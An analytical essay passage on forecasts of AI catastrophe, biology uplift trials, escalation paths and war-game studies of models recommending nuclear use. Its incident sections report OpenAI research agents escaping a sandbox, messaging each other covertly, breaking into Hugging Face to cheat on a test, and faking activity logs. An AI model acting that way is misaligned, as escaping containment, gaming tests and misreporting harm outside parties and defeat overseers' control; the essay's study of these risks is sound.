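The threshold of 50 deaths is almost the same as the one in California's law, but the $100 billion threshold is 100 times the state's figure. A single airliner crash could kill 50 people, while only a handful of disasters in history have reached $100 billion in damage. So the forecast is probably mostly about deaths, though one enormous cyberattack could satisfy it without killing anyone.

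The panel also estimated the risk of an AI-related disaster killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050, under two assumptions about progress. The median expert put the risk at 1% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI by then matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work. In the second case, the experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of such a disaster this century to AI. They reasoned that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

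The minimum death toll is 50 in one question and about 800 million in the other, which is 16 million times higher, but the probability by 2050 is only 12 to 62 times lower. Nearly all the expected deaths therefore come from very large disasters. A government that wanted to minimise deaths would care about an event that killed 50 people mainly because it was a warning or might grow into something worse.

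AI-enabled epidemics lie between these extremes. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Experiments can test whether such abilities give real attackers much help.

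*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar range with a model of attacks by lone individuals. If AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack, the modelled annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%. This adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which works out at about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar median estimates, with wide uncertainty.

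The table sets the main forecasts side by side. All the figures are medians except those from the Delphi study, which are averages.

| Group | Year | Severity asked about | Time horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk experts (Delphi study) | 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
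| Expert panel | 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 70% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | During 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI abilities |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
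| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
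| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |

### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can change the answers substantially. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and asked others how likely the same outcomes were to result from people's inability to control AI. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its answer should be no higher, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. The difference between one group's 3% and another's 5% means very little if wording alone can double an answer.

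People who answer surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than those who don't. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their experts rated only their own fields, where they may be especially concerned. Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's questions about AI, so replacing a few of them could have noticeably changed the median.

Experts and superforecasters differ most about the worst outcomes. On the 2026 panel, superforecasters thought an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage slightly more likely than the experts did. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 were about six times as high as the superforecasters' for the death of a tenth of humanity, and eight times as high for extinction. The pattern is stronger for engineered pathogens. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, specialists gave a 3% chance that one would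 kill a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance that one would cause extinction, while superforecasters gave 0.8% and 0.01%. However, the specialists expected fewer bioweapon attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did.

The groups therefore seem to disagree more about whether anything would stop disasters caused by AI or biology from growing than about whether those disasters will happen. The sceptics in the tournament argued that people would defend themselves, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that AI systems might use up resources people need to survive, and that living in a remote place would be little protection against this.

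Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who forecast these short-range questions well held much the same views about long-run risk as people who forecast them badly. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

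Simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change, did better than the typical individual. This result is poor guidance on extinction, because assuming no change would give a correct forecast every year until the year humanity went extinct.

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which may have made their estimates of risk too low, but this can explain only part of the gap between them and the experts. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to do any human job would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society.

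Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower risk estimates, with a median of 0.088% for extinction among the top fifth of superforecasters. This could mean that better forecasters worry less, although the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

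The two groups' forecasts give the same ranking for 2100 but different rankings for 2030. A risk of extinction above 1 in 8,000 outranks even an attack that is certain to kill a million people. For 2100, both groups' estimates are above that threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 30 times as high. For 2030, the AI experts' estimate of 1 in 5,000 is still above it, but the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million is far below. Nobody has the experience to tell those two levels of extinction risk apart, and the ranking over the next few years depends on the difference.

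## Tests and incidents: what AI-caused harm looks like so far

Forecasters have little evidence for estimating the chance of an AI disaster, but some of it is direct. Researchers have watched people attempt sensitive laboratory work with and without AI, and in 2026 AI systems broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. This evidence is more reliable than opinion, but it concerns events far smaller than a disaster that kills a million people.

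### Novices in the laboratory

One worry is that a chatbot could give an untrained person biology skills that normally take years to learn. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use in gene therapy.

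The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

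AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and reached significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely with AI) to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

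AI could still help a would-be attacker, because only nine people in the trial completed the central tasks, which is too few to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. A real attacker might have more training than an undergraduate, but would also have to find a laboratory.

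*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work that people can do at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Skill at answering virology questions is easier to measure than skill at keeping cells alive, but it is further from what making a virus requires. Hong and colleagues ran their trial because models were already scoring well on such questions and it was unclear whether that would help anyone in a lab.

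### From a laboratory task to a death toll

The number of people AI might kill depends on more than uplift, however precisely we measure it. To start an epidemic, someone has to want to, get the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release something that spreads faster than health services can contain it. Suppose this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and the epidemic would kill a million people. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year. If AI made the laboratory work 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else, the expected toll would rise to 1,400. Across Hong and colleagues' whole range, it could be from 740 to 2,620.

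The trial supplies only the multiplier, and I have made up the other numbers.

A test of ability also can't show how many people want to start an epidemic, or whether AI would increase that number by persuading more people that they could succeed.

We can learn even less from the trial about whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone. Its participants were following the steps for making a known virus, and no known pathogen has come close to wiping out humanity. To cause extinction, a pandemic would have to reach people on remote islands and people who isolated themselves as soon as they heard about it.

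Experts disagree about how much protection this gives us. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the specialists' figures imply about a 1 in 3 chance that an engineered pathogen that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone, while the superforecasters' figures imply about 1 in 80. No ethical experiment could settle this disagreement, so biological uplift trials mainly provide evidence about mass-casualty harm. They bear on extinction only if a large epidemic could grow into one that nobody survives, or leave too few people to rebuild.

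### The Hugging Face incident

The gap between a test and real harm is narrower for computer attacks, because they don't require a laboratory and a model can carry them out itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives results from ExploitGym, a test in which models try to break into software. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had produced at least one correct answer for 700 of the 898 tasks. This result measures what the models can do alone rather than uplift.

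The same test led to the best-documented loss of control so far. In May 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Most of the agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. Some found that they could reach both through a shared service for installing software. One internal team noticed signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't realise how significant it was. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, but within days the agents had found another way to leave messages.

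Agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks then looked for the answers elsewhere. Starting July 10, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

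The attack gained the agents nothing. Most had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how a model reached its answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and some details support that description. Hundreds of agents divided up work and shared stolen passwords, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't damage a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take power. They got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. Once people noticed, they were able to stop the agents, so the loss of control was temporary, and only a permanent loss would amount to disempowerment.

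OpenAI had also left out many of its usual precautions. In a later test, the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but an attack is easier to detect after weeks of studying it.

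### The training pauses

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was pausing part of its training. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, while it improved its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

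The incident was one of two reasons for the change. The other, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. We therefore can't tell whether the incident alone would have led to a pause.

The September pause had a simpler cause. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI had based its safety argument on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The failure came a month after the company announced tighter network controls, which makes it more worrying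 than the visit to a chatbot might suggest.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

### Incidents that nobody notices

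The known incidents are probably not a representative sample. Sustained activity by OpenAI's agents caused an outage, and their attack on Hugging Face was large enough for the company to detect. A model that worked slowly and hid its activity would be less likely to be caught, although it might be more dangerous. Mission Local reports that some of OpenAI's agents had already faked parts of their activity logs.

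Companies also choose what to disclose. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed containment failures, and that Meta, Google DeepMind and others might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. By August 19, Meta had disclosed one too. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

Independent investigators don't fully solve this problem. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, starting on June 26. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report is useful evidence of how the agents behaved, but not of why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

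### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

Some AI dangers would cause financial losses well before they caused deaths. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps payments and messages private and proves who sent them, so a criminal who could break it might be able to steal money or forge transactions.

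The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. But they moved up their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the danger seriously.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2, three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat from the flaws, but one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both assessments could be right if the flaws are serious but criminals don't have them yet. Outsiders can't check because the companies have restricted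 access to the findings.

AI's abilities in this field seem to be growing quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. By December, the findings concerned cryptography that people relied on.

The case also shows how hard a dollar threshold can be to apply. After the joint statement, the price of bitcoin rose by about $1,400 and then fell back the same day. With roughly 20 million bitcoins, that changed their total value by about $28 billion, or 28 times California's damage figure, but few people would call it property damage. Replacing vulnerable cryptography could also cost far more than $1 billion, but that money would be spent to prevent harm. If criminals did exploit the weaknesses, the losses might be spread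 across thousands of thefts over several years, none of them large enough to reach the threshold.

### Below the thresholds

None of the 2026 break-ins appears to have come close to killing 50 people. OpenAI, KQED and Mission Local report no deaths or injuries from them and don't estimate the damage in dollars.

Whether any other AI-related event has reached 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage depends partly on what counts as one event. Some experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought losses from AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks were already catastrophic, but those losses come from many separate crimes. The suicides the press has linked to chatbots also happened one at a time. Deciding what AI caused can be just as hard. If an army used AI to help choose a target and 60 people died, some would blame the software and others the officer who approved the strike.

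California's incident-reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, although they can apply to incidents with far fewer than 50 casualties. According to KQED, developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not about those that occur during safety evaluations. Mission Local reports that an official from the governor's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Neither outlet mentions a company filing a report under the rules, but one could exist because companies report to the state, not the public.

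OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, classes the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure. That label overstates the importance of a website for AI developers, but sorting incidents by type allows the database to include one in which nobody was hurt.

Officials who received thousands of trivial reports might miss an important one, and the emergency office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable. But in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more consequential.

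The Hugging Face incident was a minor data breach if judged only by deaths and damage. But it changed how OpenAI trains its models, because it showed that the company could lose control of them without realising. People who worry most about extinction or disempowerment can reasonably treat that as early evidence for their concern, since an AI system would have to escape human control before it could take over. It is weak evidence that a takeover is likely, because breaking into one company to cheat on a test doesn't require a desire to rule and is much easier than defeating everyone who would resist a takeover.

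The incident is also evidence about mass-casualty harm. OpenAI warned that people might deliberately use similar abilities in attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies said in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. This warning is a forecast, and some of the companies sell AI or cloud services. But an attacker could use the skills that OpenAI's agents used to look for test answers to shut down several hospitals, which could kill more than 50 people.

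## Escalation: how a limited AI disaster could lead to an existential one

Someone who cares only about existential catastrophe still has a reason to prevent a disaster that kills a million people if that disaster would make an existential one more likely. Ord calls such an event or condition an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of a war between great powers. Most of humanity might survive the war, but it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones.

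### The arithmetic of a risk factor

Let p be the probability of a limited disaster, r₁ the later existential risk if it happens, and r₀ the later existential risk if it doesn't. Then

total existential risk = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀ = r₀ + p × (r₁ − r₀).

The disaster contributes p × (r₁ − r₀), which is its probability times the amount by which it raises later existential risk.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI-enabled attack on power grids that would kill a million people and raise later existential risk from 5% to 6%. The possibility of this attack adds 0.2 percentage points to existential risk, which is 20% of the one-point increase. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that an AI system kills everyone without any such attack coming first. Preventing the attack would then reduce existential risk by twice as much as preventing the direct route to extinction. The two reductions would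 be equal if the attack raised later risk by half a percentage point.

The result reverses for someone who thinks direct extinction is much more likely. If its probability were 5%, the attack would have to raise later risk by 25 percentage points to contribute as much. The argument from risk factors is therefore most persuasive to people who think AI is unlikely to kill everyone directly.

The difference r₁ − r₀ is easy to overestimate. A world where terrorists release an engineered virus probably also has careless laboratories and hostile governments, so it would be dangerous even if the police had stopped the attack. The two risks must therefore describe the same world with and without the disaster. The same risk is also easy to count twice, because a researcher's 5% estimate of extinction from AI may already include extinction through an AI-triggered war.

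### Beckstead's two levels

In an early post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead distinguished two levels of disaster. A Level 1 event is a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a Level 2 event is one that ends in extinction. He described two schools among people who want to protect humanity's long-term potential. One works almost exclusively on Level 2 events, and the other has a "dual focus" on both levels.

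Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a reason for setting priorities by extinction risk. People in well-stocked bunkers could survive a nuclear war or a terrible virus, but a superintelligence could search for them.

Beckstead defended the dual focus, even assuming that the far future matters more than anything else. For almost every danger he knew of, Level 1 events seemed much more likely than extinction, and civilization might never fully recover from one of them. Multiplying the chance of a Level 1 event by the chance of never fully recovering, he guessed that Level 1 and Level 2 events threaten humanity's future about equally. He thought AI might be an exception, because it might be about as likely to cause extinction as a smaller disaster.

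The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a rough check. Subtracting a group's median forecast for extinction by 2100 from its median for the death of a tenth of humanity approximates the probability of a Level 1 event. Dividing the extinction forecast by that probability gives the chance that humanity fails to recover from a Level 1 event at which the two levels would contribute equally to existential risk.

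| Danger and forecasters | A tenth or more die, but not everyone | Extinction | Break-even chance of non-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI experts | 9% | 3% | 33% |
| AI, superforecasters | 1.75% | 0.38% | 22% |
| Engineered pathogens, specialists | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.79% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 3.9% | 0.074% | 1.9% |

Beckstead thought recovery much more likely than not but gave no figure. If the chance of non-recovery were 10%, then on the superforecasters' numbers, Level 1 events would contribute at least five times as much existential risk as direct extinction for both nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. For AI, Level 1 events would contribute about half as much as direct extinction on the superforecasters' numbers, and less than a third as much on the AI experts'. These forecasts give some support to his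 exception for AI, but Level 1 events would still be a significant part of AI's existential risk.

Nobody knows whether 10% is a reasonable figure. The recovery from the Black Death is a poor guide because that plague came before the rapid scientific and industrial progress that a disaster might now interrupt. Beckstead asked historians whether that progress was bound to happen. David Christian thought some form of industrialization was almost inevitable, while Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed the few places where most innovative science happens could halt progress for decades or permanently. A second catastrophe might wipe out humanity during the delay, or survivors in a more violent world might build advanced AI with less care. But survivors would have libraries and working machines to copy, which the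 first industrial societies lacked.

An AI-enabled attack that killed a million people would be hundreds of times smaller than a Level 1 event. It could affect humanity's survival only by growing or by changing how governments and companies behave.

### An attack blamed on the wrong state

A limited attack could grow into a nuclear war if its victim retaliated against a country that had nothing to do with it:

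1. A criminal group uses AI agents to shut down a nuclear-armed country's power grid in winter, working through hacked computers in a rival nuclear state.
2. The government blames the rival before investigators have traced the attack.
3. It retaliates by disabling some of the rival's military networks.
4. The rival knows it did nothing, so it takes the retaliation for the start of a war and fears losing control of its missiles.
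5. One side uses a nuclear weapon, the other responds, and the exchange spreads to cities.
6. Smoke from the fires cools the climate, harvests fail and famine follows.
7. The survivors never rebuild.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. The second step is plausible because OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own test, and a government whose hospitals had no electricity might not wait that long to respond. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that an AI arms race between nuclear states would make a first strike more likely, and that an advantage in cybersecurity might too.

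The last step is much less likely. Ord's estimates imply that only about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would cause an existential catastrophe. To raise existential risk by half a percentage point this way, the attack in the earlier example would have to raise the chance of full-scale nuclear war by 25 percentage points, which seems implausible for a single attack. Ord's figures are guesses, and they may leave out other dangers that a war would make worse, such as a reckless race to build AI weapons. But they suggest that escalation is a much stronger reason to fear a billion deaths than to fear extinction.

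### Repeated shocks

A society might also gradually lose its ability to recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" existential risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a blow it might once have survived.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals control networks of hacked household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of disinformation, nobody has enough public trust to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts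 grow into larger wars, from which civilization may never recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but economies also recovered from it, and the same connections let undamaged regions send food and engineers to damaged ones. Her scenario does more to explain how crises could worsen one another than why the damage would be permanent. She also leaves open how to find the threshold at which a society becomes too fragile, so governments couldn't use her account to tell how close they were to it.

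The path is more convincing if it ends in disempowerment instead of collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that political polarization makes it harder to pass laws on grave dangers, and that rivalry between states encourages AI developers to neglect safety. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls harms that follow from an earlier harm "second-order" and notes that discussions of AI risk often neglect them. After each cyberattack or epidemic, a government might let AI systems make more of its decisions because its ministries can't keep up. If the officials who could have checked those decisions retired and nobody replaced them, the government would eventually be unable to take the work back.

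*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegating to AI systems isn't disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. Monitoring would therefore need to focus on whether people keep that ability. Death tolls would be a poor measure of it, because none of the shocks on the way to disempowerment would have to kill many people.

### Less time to decide

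AI could also make a crisis more dangerous without causing it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements don't cover the analysis and lists of options that leaders see before they decide.

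Suppose a surveillance system reports unusual activity at a rival's missile bases. Within minutes, an AI system summarises the intelligence and ranks several responses. The president knows that the rival has similar tools and may act first, so she approves the top option, a nuclear threat, without asking how reliable the report is. The rival's leader must then respond to the threat in even less time. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that people who come to rely on such advice may carry it out with little thought, which effectively leaves the AI system in charge. Faster analysis could also prevent a war by exposing a false alarm before leaders act on it. The outcome depends heavily on what the systems recommend, which researchers have studied in simulated crises.

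### War games with language models

In one of the best-known early experiments, Rivera and colleagues had a single language model control eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations: a calm world, an invasion, and a cyberattack.

Every model escalated at first, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces even though they could disarm. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models trained to follow human preferences. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7% of actions by the fifth model, GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Starting the game with a cyberattack didn't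 make nuclear use more common, which is mildly reassuring about the first path to war, although the countries in the game knew who had attacked them.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether users could prevent escalation. When they told the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random reduced the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their experiment shows how much the results depend on the instructions. But the model still escalated somewhat, and a government that wanted to win a confrontation could write instructions that encouraged escalation.

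Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much more nuclear escalation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, and each announced an intention that didn't have to match its action. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose choice it had changed.

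Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, which the program's accidents escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

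The 95% figure probably overstates how often models fired nuclear weapons, because a game could count towards it even if neither side fired one. Payne counted every action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, and the higher levels include threats of strategic attack. Claude, for instance, chose such a threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

Payne's results on deadlines bear on the worry about rushed decisions. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of those with a deadline. However, the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think. A losing player had nothing to lose by gambling on the final turn, whereas a real president would have to live with the consequences. The deadline games also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

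Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended either using or threatening to use them in 8% to 23%. That combined share averaged 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real military doctrine. When the researchers added sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, nuclear recommendations rose significantly in three of the eight models, by up to eight percentage points.

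The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of the questions they recommended a nuclear option, such as a threat, in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

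Payne's 95% and Jensen and colleagues' 2% don't necessarily contradict each other. Some of the gap arises because Payne's figure is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues' is a share of individual choices. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games that long would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from threats that Payne counted as use, from opponents who fought back, and from games that somebody had to win. GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap.

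### Do simulated crises predict real ones?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Partway through the scenario, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams.

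GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Members of the simulated teams hardly disagreed with one another, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting crises, because the course of a crisis can depend heavily on who is in charge.

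The experts' choices are an imperfect guide to real decisions too. They knew that nobody would die, and few had commanded an army. Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while models in Payne's games often crossed the nuclear threshold. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that we may overestimate human restraint, because we have seen only a few nuclear crises and might have been lucky.

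War games between language models are therefore poor evidence of how likely a nuclear war is. They are better evidence of what advice a government might get from these systems, and that advice looks unreliable. They don't show whether bad advice would change a leader's decision. Researchers could study this by giving some expert teams an AI adviser and others none, then comparing their choices. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models decide together. They also want experts to answer their benchmark's scenarios, since it has no human baseline.

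### Could a limited disaster make us safer?

The risk-factor formula also covers disasters that lower later risk. Suppose the attack on power grids shocked governments into regulating AI well enough to cut later existential risk by two percentage points. Since the attack itself adds one point, later risk would fall from 5% to 4%, and a 20% chance of the attack would subtract 0.2 points from total existential risk instead of adding 0.2. This wouldn't be a reason to let the attack happen, since governments could pass the same rules without a million deaths. But someone concerned only with existential risk couldn't use escalation as a reason to prevent it.

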